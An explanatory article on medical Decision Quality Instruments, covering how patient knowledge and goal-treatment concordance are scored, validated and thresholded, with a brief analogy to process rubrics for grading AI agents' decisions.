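# Decision Quality Instruments in medicine and what they suggest for scoring AI agents' decisions

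## What makes a treatment decision good when no option is best for everyone

A Decision Quality Instrument (DQI) is a short patient survey about one medical decision. Researchers use the answers to judge whether patients knew the key facts and whether the treatment they received fits the goals they report. Karen Sepucha and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital developed most of these surveys, for decisions such as whether to replace a worn knee, operate on a herniated disc or remove a breast.

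Breast surgery shows why decision quality instruments are needed. Most women with early-stage breast cancer can choose between a mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, and a lumpectomy, which removes the tumour and a margin of tissue around it and is followed by radiation. Guidelines treat the two as equivalent for survival, as Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues (2012) note in *Measuring decision quality*, their test of the breast surgery instrument. The operations differ in how the body looks afterwards, the need for radiation, the likelihood of a second operation and the risk that the cancer comes back in the same area. Two women with the same tumour can therefore need different operations if one mainly wants to avoid radiation and the other mainly wants to keep her breast.

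The rate of mastectomy or of breast-conserving surgery (lumpectomy), which some researchers have proposed as a measure of quality, is inadequate because it doesn't show whether each woman got the operation she would want if she knew the facts. In the 2012 study, 168 of 440 women (38%) had had a mastectomy, but we can't tell from that figure whether too many did. Suppose that 60 of every 100 women would want a lumpectomy if they knew the facts, and the other 40 would want a mastectomy. A hospital could match those rates exactly, with 60 lumpectomies and 40 mastectomies, and still have given lumpectomies to all 40 women who wanted a mastectomy and mastectomies to 40 women who wanted a lumpectomy. Eighty of the 100 women would then have had the wrong operation. The mistake would not show up in survival figures, since the women would be expected to live just as long either way.

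Such mismatches happen. One woman quoted in *Decision Quality*, a web page by the Health Decision Sciences Center (HDSC), where Sepucha's group works, would have preferred a mastectomy, "but that wasn't an option I was given". Her doctors told her they would do a lumpectomy, and she still worries. In a table of surgery rates, she counts as a success for breast conservation. Doctors also can't be relied on to guess what their patients want. When Sepucha's group asked patients and clinicians to pick the three most important goals for this decision, 71% of clinicians included keeping the breast, compared with 7% of patients.

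### Preference-sensitive decisions, shared decisions and decision aids

The choice between the two operations is a preference-sensitive decision, meaning that the options are medically acceptable and the best one depends on what the person cares about. Whether to give antibiotics for bacterial meningitis is not such a decision. The term comes from research on health spending. Wennberg (2005), in *Variation in Use of Medicare Services Among Regions*, separated preference-sensitive care from "effective care", which the evidence on outcomes shows to be necessary. He argued that the usual problem with effective care is that too few patients get it, while preference-sensitive care tends to be misused. On that view, a campaign to raise or lower the number of operations would not correct the misuse.

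In shared decision making, the clinician and patient choose together. The clinician contributes evidence on the options and their likely results, and the patient contributes her goals and knowledge of her own circumstances. The National Academies, which advise the United States government on science and medicine, point out that the clinician does not have to agree to every request. The options still have to be medically reasonable.

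A decision aid is a booklet, video or program that sets out a patient's options and their likely results. It prepares the patient to talk with the clinician and does not recommend an option. *Developing a quality criteria framework for patient decision aids* (Elwyn, O'Connor and colleagues, 2006) reports that academic institutions had developed about 15 aids by 1999 and that more than 500 existed by 2006. Some cited no evidence for their claims, and some slanted the presentation. So when an aid changes how many people have surgery, it may have helped them or merely steered them.

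### Two attempts to define a good decision

The case for measuring decisions directly grew out of practice variation, the observation that doctors in different places treat similar patients at different rates. In *Policy support for patient-centered care*, Sepucha, Fowler and Mulley (2004) argued that guidelines and measures of appropriateness had done little to reduce this variation or the underlying quality problems, and called for policies to support routine measurement of decision quality. Drawing partly on that article, a 2010 review by Sepucha and Ozanne said that a decision is good to the extent that it reflects the preferences of a well-informed patient and is carried out. In *Informing And Involving Patients To Improve The Quality Of Medical Decisions*, Fowler, Levin and Sepucha (2011) argued that good care must be both medically appropriate and wanted by patients who know what they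 are choosing, and that patient surveys are needed to find out whether care meets this standard.

Meanwhile, the makers and users of decision aids had formed the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration. In the 2006 paper, Elwyn and colleagues define decision quality as the extent to which patients' decisions are consistent with their informed values. The glossary of the collaboration's *IPDAS Voting Document* (2005) is slightly stronger, requiring that patients "choose and receive" the matching option. Including "receive" covers cases like that of the woman who wanted a mastectomy, which suited her, but got a lumpectomy.

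Being informed matters as much as getting a treatment that fits one's goals. A woman who has her breast removed because she wrongly believes this will lengthen her life gets the treatment she asked for, but her decision was not informed. A DQI therefore yields both a knowledge score and a concordance score. The knowledge score is the percentage of factual questions a patient answers correctly. The concordance score is the percentage of patients in a group whose treatment matches the one a statistical model predicts, mainly from their goals.

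The IPDAS definition is sensible and has real support, mostly from people already in the field. It comes from a Delphi process in which 122 people from 14 countries rated a list of criteria for decision aids, saw how the others had rated them, and then rated them again. The definition itself was supplied in the glossary and was not one of the items rated, though later papers cite it as the product of an international consensus. The closest item on the list was evidence that an aid brings informed patients' choices closer to what they care about most, and its median rating in the first round was 8 out of 9. The organisers gave patients, practitioners, policy makers and researchers equal weight, although 77 of the 122 were researchers. They also invited only people who already knew about decision aids, and Elwyn and colleagues concede that some raters may have favoured the aids from the start.

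### What decision quality is not

It is easy to mistake a good outcome for a good decision. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* (Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues, 2013) compares a treatment choice to a bet, which should be judged by its odds and not by its result. A patient may reasonably decide that the benefits of surgery outweigh its risks and then suffer a severe complication that nobody foresaw. The complication is a reason to improve the operation, but it does not show that she chose badly. Grading decisions by health outcomes also requires somebody to fix what counts as a better outcome for everyone, a problem that better statistics would not solve. Some patients refuse chemotherapy because avoiding its severe side effects matters more to them than a gain in short-term survival, and a scale that always ranked longer life higher would give all of their decisions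 lower scores.

Outcomes can also affect how patients answer the survey. Elwyn and Miron-Shatz argued in 2010 that researchers should assess the decision process before and just after the patient uses a decision aid, because people remember the process differently once they know the outcome. The women in the 2012 breast surgery study answered on average 31 months after diagnosis. A woman whose cancer had returned by then might well give a different account of what had mattered to her.

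Satisfaction is also separate from decision quality. A woman whose surgeon never mentioned mastectomy may be content with her lumpectomy, but that doesn't show she would have chosen it had she known about both options. The definition does leave out something the public values. In a national survey that the IPDAS Collaboration summarised for its voters, people listed being satisfied with the decision alongside being informed and choosing in line with their values. Sepucha's group treats satisfaction and regret as separate measures, so researchers can study whether they correlate with decision quality.

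Patients can feel informed without being informed. The Decisional Conflict Scale, a questionnaire that 47 of the 86 trials in the 2013 review used, asks patients how far they agree that they understand their options, whereas a DQI tests their knowledge with factual questions. Both measures are useful, since a patient who knows the facts but feels lost may need another kind of help, but only the factual one counts towards decision quality.

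Finally, decision quality can be confused with the quality of the consultation. A surgeon may explain both operations fairly and ask what matters to the patient, who may still get the odds backwards. Another patient may read about the operations herself and choose the one that suits her, with little help from a hurried surgeon. The 2013 review lists five marks of a good process: the patient recognises that there is a decision to make, feels informed, is clear about what matters to her, discusses it with the clinician, and takes part in deciding. In the IPDAS Collaboration's earlier *IPDAS 2005* checklist, knowing the options is a process criterion, and the only criterion for decision quality is the match between the option and what matters to the informed patient. By 2013, tested knowledge was part of decision quality, while feeling informed was still part of the process.

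The two scores of a DQI describe the decision, and separate questions cover the conversation, for example whether the doctor encouraged the patient to talk about her concerns. Researchers have often neglected both the conversation and the match between choices and values. Of the 86 trials, 59 tested knowledge, but only 13 reported whether choices matched values and only 8 measured whether patients had discussed their goals with a clinician.

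### Rival definitions

Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, examined 16 systematic reviews and concluded that there is still no consensus on how to define or measure informed choice. They treated decision quality, informed consent and informed decision making as overlapping concepts, and no two reviews defined the same concept in identical words. Most definitions of a good decision require a match with the patient's values, yet the studies measured knowledge far more often. Ten of the reviews noted that investigators kept writing new questionnaires when validated ones existed. Sprosen and colleagues rated ten of the 16 reviews as at high risk of bias, largely because those reviews had not checked the quality of the studies they covered. This weakens any conclusion about how well particular instruments perform, but it hardly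 affects the finding of disagreement, which readers can check by comparing the definitions. A DQI score therefore reflects one definition among several, and readers cannot directly compare it with an "informed choice" rate from another trial.

"Decision quality" is also the name of an older idea in business. Ronald Howard at Stanford and Howard Raiffa at Harvard developed its foundations in the 1960s as part of decision analysis, and consultants such as Carl Spetzler later brought it to companies. It too judges a decision as of the moment someone makes it, regardless of the outcome, but it has more requirements: a useful frame for the problem, a good set of alternatives, reliable information, clear values, sound reasoning and commitment to act. A decision is only as good as the weakest of these six. A DQI tests information and compares values with the treatment received. It does not examine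 the reasoning in between, so a patient who reached the matching operation by luck, or because her surgeon favoured it, scores as well as one who thought it through. The medical version also accepts more kinds of reasons. Sepucha and colleagues explain in the 2012 study that strict normative theories of choice count only the value a person places on states of health, whereas their instrument also counts goals such as a short recovery or fewer operations.

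### Reliability and validity

Anyone who scores decisions has to show that the scores mean something, and psychologists divide this task in two. One part is reliability, which means that a woman who answers the same questions again should get about the same score if nothing relevant has changed. To check this in the 2012 study, Sepucha's group mailed some of the women an identical survey about four weeks after they had returned the first. Reliability of this kind is usually summarized by the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is near 1 when almost all the variation in scores comes from differences between people, and near 0 when one person's two scores differ about as much as two strangers' scores do. The group's target was an ICC above 0.7.

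Validity is whether the score measures what it claims to measure. A survey that scored women by their height would be extremely reliable, but it wouldn't measure the quality of their decisions. Validity is harder to establish than reliability because there is no perfect measure of a good decision to compare the instrument with. The researchers therefore wrote down in advance what should be true if the instrument worked, then checked. For content validity, more than 70% of clinicians should report that the questions cover the key content well, and at least a fifth of patients should place each goal among their top three. For known-groups validity, the score should separate people who are expected to differ, so clinicians should know more than patients, and patients more than healthy women who have never faced the choice. For predictive validity, patients whose treatment matched their goals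 should be more confident in the decision and regret it less. Each test the instrument passes makes it more credible.

Anyone who grades the decisions of an AI agent faces a similar difficulty. An agent is a program that takes actions with some independence, such as booking travel or choosing a supplier, on behalf of a person or organisation called its principal. Suppose an agent pays extra for a refundable ticket and the trip goes ahead. The choice may still have been good even though the refund wasn't needed, depending on how likely a cancellation was and how much the principal minds losing the fare. Many outcomes also arrive too late to help the grader. One response is to use a process rubric, a list of criteria for grading how a decision was made, which can be applied before the outcome is known. Like a DQI, the rubric needs evidence about facts and about fit with goals. But while a patient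 both learns the facts and has the goals, an agent handles the facts for a principal who has the goals.

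## Choosing the key facts and scoring what patients know

A knowledge score depends heavily on which facts the developers ask about. Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues (2011) describe each stage of choosing the facts for an instrument on osteoarthritis of the hip and knee, the joint wear that leads many people to have a joint replaced. Their paper, *Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis*, includes the questions and the answers that patients and clinicians gave.

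### From evidence review to field test

Using published evidence on treating osteoarthritis and comments from patient focus groups, the team listed the facts that seemed essential to the decision and the goals that seemed to matter in it. Then 88 patients and 51 clinical experts rated the lists for importance, accuracy and completeness. Both groups were convenience samples, meaning people the researchers could easily reach, so the ratings may not represent patients or clinicians in general.

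Survey specialists next turned the facts and goals into questions and tested them on 10 patients in cognitive interviews. In a cognitive interview, the patient fills in the survey while an interviewer watches, then explains how she understood each question and arrived at her answer. The team reworded questions based on these interviews.

These early stages can change what an instrument covers as well as its wording. For colorectal cancer screening, Sepucha, Feibelmann and colleagues (2014), in *Development and evaluation of a new survey instrument*, used the ratings to add questions on how often people need each test and which tests involve sedation. They also dropped a numerical estimate of how much screening improves disease-free survival. For depression, Brodney, Valentine and Sepucha (2021), in *Psychometric evaluation of a decision quality instrument for medication decisions*, learned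 from patients that people often decide about medicine and counselling at different times, so they wrote separate questions for each.

The last stage is a field test. Sepucha and colleagues mailed the hip and knee survey to 489 patients in the United States who, in the past two years, had either had a joint replaced or discussed surgery and decided against it. Of these, 382 replied, as did 45 of the 77 clinicians who received the knowledge questions. The team also used the survey in a randomised trial in Canada, where 127 patients who were still deciding answered it by phone. All of them had the hospital's standard booklet, and about half also had a decision aid made up of a video and a second booklet. The team could use the mailed survey to check whether answers stay stable, and the trial to check whether scores rise when patients get better information.

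Some instruments do not yet have field-test data. The Health Decision Sciences Center, Sepucha's group at Massachusetts General Hospital, lists 14 instruments and numbers their versions by how much testing they have had. Version 1.0 instruments have been through cognitive interviews, and version 2.0 instruments also have field-test data. The instruments for spinal stenosis, coronary artery disease and early prostate cancer are still at 1.0.

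### Which questions the developers drop

After the field test, a steering group of survey researchers, decision scientists and clinicians looked for questions that were too easy, too hard, redundant or badly laid out, and for ratings that bunched at one end of the scale. In the breast surgery study, Sepucha and colleagues counted a question as too easy if healthy volunteers scored above 80% on it, and too hard if clinicians averaged below 50%. They counted two questions as redundant if the correlation between them exceeded 0.8. The hip and knee paper gives no numerical limits.

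The hip and knee team dropped a question about the usefulness of imaging as too hard. Only 43% of clinicians answered it correctly, and it would be odd to call patients uninformed for missing something that most of their doctors also missed. But if the answer key was right, the result revealed a gap in what clinicians were telling patients, and dropping the question hides it.

In the chemotherapy study, led by Clara Lee, Sepucha and colleagues dropped two questions as too easy, one on whether breast cancer can come back after chemotherapy and one on whether some women lose their hair. Of these field tests, this one also came closest to removing questions for redundancy. Four questions asked women to write in a number, such as how many of 100 women would be free of cancer in ten years. The team recommended keeping only two, because patients had trouble telling the four scenarios apart and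 the extra answers added little. The researchers did not report dropping a question because of a correlation above 0.8 in any of these field tests.

Bunching mainly affected the goals. In the hip and knee survey, 71% of patients gave "relieve pain" the top rating of 10, and 77% gave it to "not be limited in what you can do". When so many patients give a goal the same rating, it does little to separate those who want surgery from those who don't. The team still kept both goals because more than 95% of patients who had surgery put each among their top three. The other teams made the same exception, so bunching led to warnings and suggested revisions but no deletions. The teams instead deleted goals that few people cared about. Only 5% of women in the chemotherapy study put avoiding the cost of further treatment in their top three, and only 6% of people in the colorectal study chose avoiding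 the liquid that cleans out the colon before a test.

Deletion rules can also remove facts that matter. *Development and psychometric evaluation of a decision quality instrument for lung cancer* (Tan, Lopez-Olivo and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest instrument, which is for lung cancer screening. The researchers calculated an index of discrimination for each question, which is the percentage of correct answers among the top quarter of scorers minus the percentage among the bottom quarter. One question was about how much screening lowers the chance of dying from lung cancer, and 2.7% of patients got it right. The researchers dropped it because its index was only 7.6%.

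A question that almost every patient misses is useless for ranking patients, but a clinic checking whether its patients are informed still needs to find out that almost none of them know how much screening helps. Tan and colleagues kept three other questions with weak indexes, including one on radiation exposure, because experts on the team judged the content necessary. They could have kept the question about benefit for the same reason. The colorectal team had also dropped its numerical estimate of benefit, so a patient can get full marks on either screening instrument without knowing how large the benefit is.

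### How answers become a score

The calculation is simple:

knowledge score = 100 × (points earned ÷ number of questions)

A correct answer earns one point. If a question has several parts, such as a list of possible complications to mark yes or no, each correct part earns an equal share of the point. The hip and knee version that Sepucha and colleagues analysed has eight questions, five with a single answer and three with several parts. Suppose a patient gets four of the five single-answer questions right, three of the four parts on pain relief, two of the four on complications and three of the five on the side effects of painkillers. She earns 4 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 5.85 of the 8 points, a score of 73%. A patient who answers fewer than half of the questions gets no score.

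One of the easier questions is "Over time, without surgery, what usually happens to the pain from hip/knee osteoarthritis?" 90% of patients and 87% of clinicians chose the correct answer, that it gets worse. A harder one is how many of 100 people who have the operation will have a serious complication within three months. The answer is fewer than 5, which 43% of patients and 69% of clinicians knew. Both questions count equally in the score, although clinicians did not think all the facts equally important. Nearly all (92%) called the risk of serious complications essential for patients to know, and half said the same of the side effects of medicines.

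The answer key changes over time. In 2011 the correct answer for how long most people take to return to their usual activities was 3 to 9 months. MGH Health Decision Sciences Center's *Hip and Knee Osteoarthritis Decision Quality Instrument User Guide* (2014), last reviewed in 2024, gives 2 to 6 months. A patient who expects to need eight months would no longer be scored as correct.

Instruments also differ in whether they let patients answer "I am not sure." The 2011 hip and knee survey offered that answer and gave it no points. In the chemotherapy study, between 11% and 49% of women chose it, depending on the question. The researchers recommended removing it because it seemed to make patients look less informed than they were. The current hip and knee instrument leaves it out, so patients who are unsure have to guess, although users of the instrument may put it back.

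This choice can change scores a lot. In the chemotherapy survey, 20% of women knew that fewer than 5 in 100 have a serious side effect such as another cancer or a heart problem, and 47% said they were not sure. If the unsure women had guessed at random among the four answers, about 32% of all the women would have been right, with no increase in knowledge.

Blank answers usually score zero. The exception is the breast surgery study, which gave a blank the average score of a random guess, or a quarter of a point for a question with four possible responses. A woman who skipped a question therefore scored higher on it than one who said she was not sure. Only about 1% of answers were blank, so this hardly affected the averages.

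Developers of questionnaires usually report internal consistency, which is how closely the answers to different questions vary together, often measured by Cronbach's alpha. This makes sense for an anxiety questionnaire, where every question covers a sign of the same condition. Sepucha's group does not report it for knowledge scores, because knowledge of the different facts doesn't reflect a single underlying trait. A patient needs to know both how long recovery takes and about blood clots, but may know only the first.

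The argument is sound, but the developers do not follow it consistently. Brodney and colleagues flagged questions that correlated weakly with the total score, and the breast surgery team dropped a question on which high scorers tended to do worse than low scorers. Both checks make sense only if patients who know one fact tend to know the others.

### What patients knew

The table gives the average knowledge scores from five field tests. Healthy controls are volunteers who have never had the disease. The retest figures are intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) between two surveys taken about four to six weeks apart. The target was again 0.7.

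| Decision | Study | Patients | Clinicians | Healthy controls | With and without decision aid | Retest ICC, full score | Retest ICC, five questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip or knee replacement | Sepucha and colleagues, 2011 | 61% | 78% | – | 68% and 54% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Breast surgery | Sepucha and colleagues, 2012 | 53% | 88% | 49% | – | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Chemotherapy | Sepucha and colleagues, 2014 | 40% | 71% | 29% | – | 0.75 | – |
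| Colorectal screening | Sepucha and colleagues, 2014 | 74% online, 41% in clinics | 89% | – | 84% and 64% | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Depression medicine | Brodney and colleagues, 2021 | 63% | 81% | – | 64% and 61% | 0.65 | 0.57 |

The questions differ in difficulty, so these scores do not show that chemotherapy patients are less informed than joint replacement patients. Clinicians also scored lower on chemotherapy than on joint replacement. Comparisons within a row are more reliable, but the groups may still differ in other ways. In the colorectal study, 57% of the online group had finished college, compared with 10% of the clinic group, and people answering at home could look up answers.

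Clinicians outscored patients every time, but they would on almost any test of medical facts. Comparing patients with healthy volunteers is a harder test, and the breast surgery instrument failed it. Patients scored only about 3 points higher, which could be chance. The volunteers did better on one question, with 68% of them knowing that cancer is more likely to return in the treated breast after a lumpectomy, compared with 46% of patients. Sepucha and colleagues suggest that the patients had forgotten some facts, or that the 35 volunteers were unusually knowledgeable because they worked in health care. In the chemotherapy study, similar volunteers did score well below patients.

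The best evidence that the score responds to information comes from the randomised comparisons, where the two groups should differ only in whether they received a decision aid. The aid raised scores by 14 points for joint replacement and 20 points for colorectal screening, but by only 3 points for depression, which Brodney and colleagues do not consider a meaningful difference. They note that they wrote the questions separately from the aid, although it contained the answers, and that some patients may not have looked at the aid.

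The size of the gain may depend partly on how closely the questions follow a particular aid. In the colorectal study, 82% of people given the aid knew how many in 100 die of colon cancer, compared with 64% of clinicians. The people given the aid had probably seen the figure a week or two earlier.

Most clinicians said the questions covered the key facts very or extremely well. The share was 71% for joint replacement, 76% for breast surgery, 81% for colorectal screening and 62% for chemotherapy, which was below the 70% target.

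### How stable the scores are

The hip and knee paper gives two figures for retest reliability, 0.81 in the abstract and 0.83 in the results. The second is probably right, since it has a confidence interval (0.75 to 0.89) and the user guide repeats it. Both are well above the target of 0.70. The chemotherapy instrument also meets the target and the breast surgery instrument just reaches it, but the instruments for colorectal screening and depression fall short.

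An ICC of 0.65 means that about a third of the variation in scores comes from something other than lasting differences between patients, such as guessing or a lapse of attention. Brodney and colleagues label their ICC as the type that measures the reliability of two surveys averaged together. If the label is correct, the reliability of a single survey is below 0.65.

Even a moderately reliable score can compare two hospitals, because random errors largely cancel out in an average over a few hundred patients. Judging one patient is harder. Scores in the hip and knee survey had a standard deviation of 21 points, and with an ICC of 0.83, a patient's score would typically fall about 9 points above or below her long-run average. A patient who scores 64% one month could easily score 55% the next, even if her knowledge hasn't changed.

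### What the five-question forms lose

Clinicians asked for shorter surveys that they could use before a visit to find gaps in a patient's knowledge. Sepucha's group has made five-question versions of most of the instruments. The short versions rank patients in fairly similar order to the full ones. Their correlation with the full score is 0.92 or more for joint replacement, 0.89 for colorectal screening, 0.80 for breast surgery and 0.76 for depression. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the five questions are also part of the full score.

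Reliability drops more in the short forms. Those for breast surgery, colorectal screening and depression all have an ICC of 0.60 or less, though the one for joint replacement is much more reliable, at 0.80. In the lung screening study, only the 15-question score had acceptable retest reliability.

But the joint replacement form loses content. The five questions in the current version cover which treatment relieves pain best, how long recovery takes, how often the new joint needs replacing, how many people have less pain afterwards and how many have serious complications. This version omits the earlier questions on whether exercise, physical therapy or painkillers can help and on what painkillers do over time. A patient can therefore get full marks while knowing almost nothing about the alternatives to surgery. The breast surgery researchers acknowledge that clinicians approved the full set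 of questions and might think less of a set of five.

Guessing also affects the result more on a short form. If passing requires three right answers out of five and each question has four options, someone who knows none of the facts and guesses every answer has about a 10% chance of passing. Someone who knows two of the facts and guesses the rest has a 58% chance.

### Who decides when a patient is informed

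The evidence on osteoarthritis doesn't establish how many facts are enough, so the developers had to choose a threshold. Sepucha and colleagues suggested 68%, the average score of patients who had received the decision aid. For colorectal screening they used the same method and got 84%, a score that only two people in the clinic sample reached. In a 2005 pilot study for breast cancer, they had classed patients who scored 40% or less as uninformed. In 2016 the National Quality Forum, an American organisation that reviews measures of health care quality, endorsed a measure for hip and knee surgery in which adequate knowledge means a score of 60% or more. The MGH Health Decision Sciences Center gives that threshold in its guide without explaining the choice.

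Using the average score of the decision aid group as the threshold shows what patients can achieve with good information, but it also means that about half of the patients who received the aid will count as uninformed. The threshold also depends on how good the aid is. The instrument's developers were not entirely independent of the aid, since Sepucha and three co-authors on the hip and knee paper received salary or research support from the foundation that helped to produce it.

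Raising the threshold from 60% to 68% changes the results substantially. If scores in the Canadian trial followed a bell curve, about 38% of patients without the aid would count as informed at 60%, and about 23% at 68%. About a quarter of the clinicians in the mailed survey would fail at the higher threshold.

Any percentage threshold also treats the facts as interchangeable. A woman choosing breast surgery might get four of five questions right but wrongly believe that mastectomy makes women live longer. She scores 80% and passes, though that one mistake could decide which operation she has. A better rule would require patients to know a few essential facts and count the others towards a total. The clinicians' ratings of each question would be a sensible starting point for choosing the essential facts, but patients should help choose them, because doctors and patients do not always agree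 on what matters.

### What a right answer shows

A right answer shows that a patient knows a fact when she fills in the survey, but not that she used it when she decided. She may have learned the complication rate afterwards, or known it and ignored it because her surgeon seemed confident. Sepucha and colleagues accept that the hip and knee questions cover key facts and do not test deeper comprehension. A patient can choose "fewer than 5" from a list without considering what that risk would mean for her.

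Wrong answers are more informative than right ones, at least when patients answer close to the time of the decision. A patient who believes that half of all artificial joints fail within 15 years cannot have weighed the true figure. A low score is therefore good evidence that something went wrong, but a patient with a high score may still have decided badly for other reasons.

Asking patients how informed they feel can't replace testing what they know. The pilot study *New Instruments to Measure Decision Quality for Breast Cancer* (Sepucha, Ozanne and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 40 breast cancer survivors about each of two treatment decisions. The typical woman rated herself 12 out of 15 on feeling informed but answered only 40% of the surgery questions or 50% of the drug treatment questions correctly. How informed women felt was almost unrelated to how many questions they got right, with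 correlations of 0.09 and 0.10.

A much larger trial had a similar result. In *Impact of a web‐based breast cancer surgery decision aid on knowledge* (Schumacher, Hanlon and colleagues, 2026), women in clinics that offered an online aid felt more informed than women receiving usual care but did not score reliably higher on the five knowledge questions (70% versus 66%). However, only 44% of the women in the aid group looked at the aid. The researchers also asked about feeling informed before the visit to the surgeon and tested knowledge after it, so the surgeons may have narrowed an earlier gap in knowledge.

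Scores are harder to interpret when patients answer long after their decision. Only 57% of the women in the breast surgery survey knew that survival is the same after either operation. Sepucha and colleagues report that 98% knew it when Collins and colleagues surveyed newly diagnosed patients in 2009. Forgetting may explain part of the 41-point gap, since the first group answered about two and a half years after diagnosis. But the women in the Collins study had just watched a decision aid and had not yet seen their surgeons, so they may also have been better informed.

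Other results suggest that forgetting is the smaller part. The usual-care patients in the trial by Schumacher and colleagues received the five questions the day after their clinic visit and averaged 66%. The women in the older survey averaged 61% on the five-question score after a much longer delay. The comparison is rough because the two groups came from different clinics, but a difference of only 5 points makes a large loss of memory unlikely.

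Patients can also learn from the treatment itself. In the hip and knee studies, 62% of the patients surveyed about a year after deciding knew how long recovery takes, compared with 41% of the trial patients who were still deciding and had no decision aid. Many in the first group had been through the recovery. But 57% of the first group said that exercise can relieve the pain, compared with 77% of the second. A late survey can therefore make patients look either better or worse informed than they were when they chose.

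The best time to test knowledge is after the patient has talked with the surgeon and before the operation. For the endorsed hip and knee measure, the suggested time is instead one to six months after surgery. Patients then have less time to forget than in the breast surgery study, but every patient will have learned something from the operation that they could not have known when they agreed to it.

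## Matching a patient's goals to the treatment received

A patient can know every key fact and still get a treatment that doesn't suit her. A DQI therefore includes a list of goals and concerns, which she rates from 0 (not at all important) to 10 (extremely important), and researchers compare her ratings with the treatment she had. This is harder than marking a knowledge test because there is no answer key. If she rates "relieve pain" 9 and "avoid surgery" 6, nobody can tell from those two numbers whether she should have had the operation. To calculate a concordance score, researchers instead compare her with the other patients in the survey. They use a statistical model to estimate which treatment people with ratings like hers usually had, and she counts as a match if she had it too.

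### A method from prostate surgery

Sepucha's group adapted the method from research on men with an enlarged prostate, a benign condition that makes it hard to urinate. The men could choose surgery or "watchful waiting", monitoring the symptoms without operating. In *Patient reactions to a program designed to facilitate patient participation* (1995), Barry, Fowler and colleagues showed 421 men at three urology practices an interactive video program about the options. Of these, 373 gave usable ratings of how they felt about their current symptoms and about the prospect of sexual problems after surgery. The researchers followed the men for three months to see who had the operation.

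Men who felt bad about their symptoms had seven times the odds of having surgery, and men who felt bad about the possible sexual problems had one-fifth the odds. The estimates were imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the first was 2.9 to 16.6), but both were in the direction expected if the men chose according to what bothered them. Barry and colleagues concluded that the men's decisions were consistent with their preferences. Sepucha's group used the same kind of model to label each patient's treatment as a match or a mismatch.

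### The formula

The model is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of something that either happens or doesn't. For hip and knee patients, the event is having surgery:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

- p is the predicted probability that the patient had surgery, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of surgery. A probability of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4, or four to one.
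- ln is the natural logarithm.
- x₁ to xₖ are the patient's ratings of her goals, along with any other characteristics in the model, such as which joint is worn. The number of these factors is k.
- b₁ to bₖ are the weights. The computer chooses them so that the predictions fit the treatments that patients actually had as closely as possible.
- b₀ is the intercept, which sets the starting odds for a patient whose other values are all zero.

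If z is the whole right-hand side, the probability is p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718. The weights are easier to understand as odds ratios. When a patient's rating of a goal goes up by one point and everything else stays the same, the odds of surgery are multiplied by e^b, the odds ratio for that goal.

A patient matches if p is above 0.5 and she had surgery, or if p is 0.5 or below and she did not. The score for the group is then:

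concordance score = 100 × (patients who match ÷ all patients)

### The hip and knee model

Sepucha and colleagues fitted the model to the 382 patients in their mailed survey, of whom 235 had had a joint replaced and 147 had not. They included all seven goals, age, education, gender and joint. Only two goals clearly predicted treatment after adjustment for the other factors. Each extra point for "not be limited in what you can do" multiplied the odds of surgery by 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.11), and each extra point for "avoid surgery" multiplied them by 0.81 (0.75 to 0.88). The odds of surgery for patients with a bad knee were about a third of those for patients with a bad hip who gave the same ratings.

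"Relieve pain" was not a significant predictor, because both groups rated it highly, with an average of 9.5 among surgical patients and 8.5 among the others.

The model's c-statistic was 0.81, which means that if one patient who had surgery and one who did not are picked at random, there is about a four in five chance that the model gives the higher probability of surgery to the patient who had it. Random guessing would give a c-statistic of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

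The model correctly predicted the treatment that 73% of patients had, but predicting surgery for everyone, regardless of their goals, would have been correct for 62%. Sepucha and colleagues also tested the model on the same patients they had used to fit it, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it would be on new patients.

The mismatches were more common among patients who had not had surgery. Of these, 41% had ratings that suggested a preference for surgery, while 18% of surgical patients had ratings that suggested a preference for avoiding it. The two figures differ in practical meaning because a knee replacement can't be reversed, while, as the researchers point out, patients who haven't had surgery may still have it.

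### How one rating changes the prediction

Suppose two patients give identical answers, except that the first rates "avoid surgery" 2 and the second rates it 9. Assume the model gives the first patient a 0.80 probability of surgery. That probability is made up for the example, but the rest follows from the published odds ratio.

The first patient's odds of surgery are 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4. The second patient's rating is seven points higher, which multiplies the odds by 0.81 to the seventh power, or about 0.23. Her odds are 4 × 0.23 = 0.92, and her probability is 0.92 ÷ 1.92, or about 0.48. The model predicts surgery for the first patient and no surgery for the second. If both had surgery, the first would count as a match and the second as a mismatch.

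The user guide from the MGH Health Decision Sciences Center gives a complete equation, so readers can calculate probabilities without assuming a starting point:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = −4.25 + 0.584 × (not be limited) − 0.229 × (avoid surgery) + 0.968 × (hip)

Here "hip" is 1 for a hip patient and 0 for a knee patient. The weights differ somewhat from those in the paper, presumably because this version leaves out the factors that were not significant. A knee patient who rates "not be limited" 10 has a predicted probability of surgery of 0.76 if she rates "avoid surgery" 2, and 0.39 if she rates it 9. The prediction changes from surgery to no surgery when her rating of "avoid surgery" reaches 7.

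The equation gives any hip patient who rates "not be limited" 10 a predicted probability of surgery above 0.5, however she rates "avoid surgery". If she rates both goals 10, the probability is 0.57, so she counts as a mismatch if she then avoids surgery, even though she gave that goal the highest possible rating. This can't be rare, because most patients in the survey gave "not be limited" the top rating.

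### Why the score is for groups

It would make no sense to judge the hip patient's own decision by her result. Sepucha and colleagues warn that the weights describe the whole population of patients and that individuals may weigh the same goals differently. Of two patients who rate both goals 10, one may be willing to put up with a bad hip for years to avoid surgery, while the other may hate the idea of surgery but want to go hiking again. Because their ratings are the same, the model assigns them the same probability.

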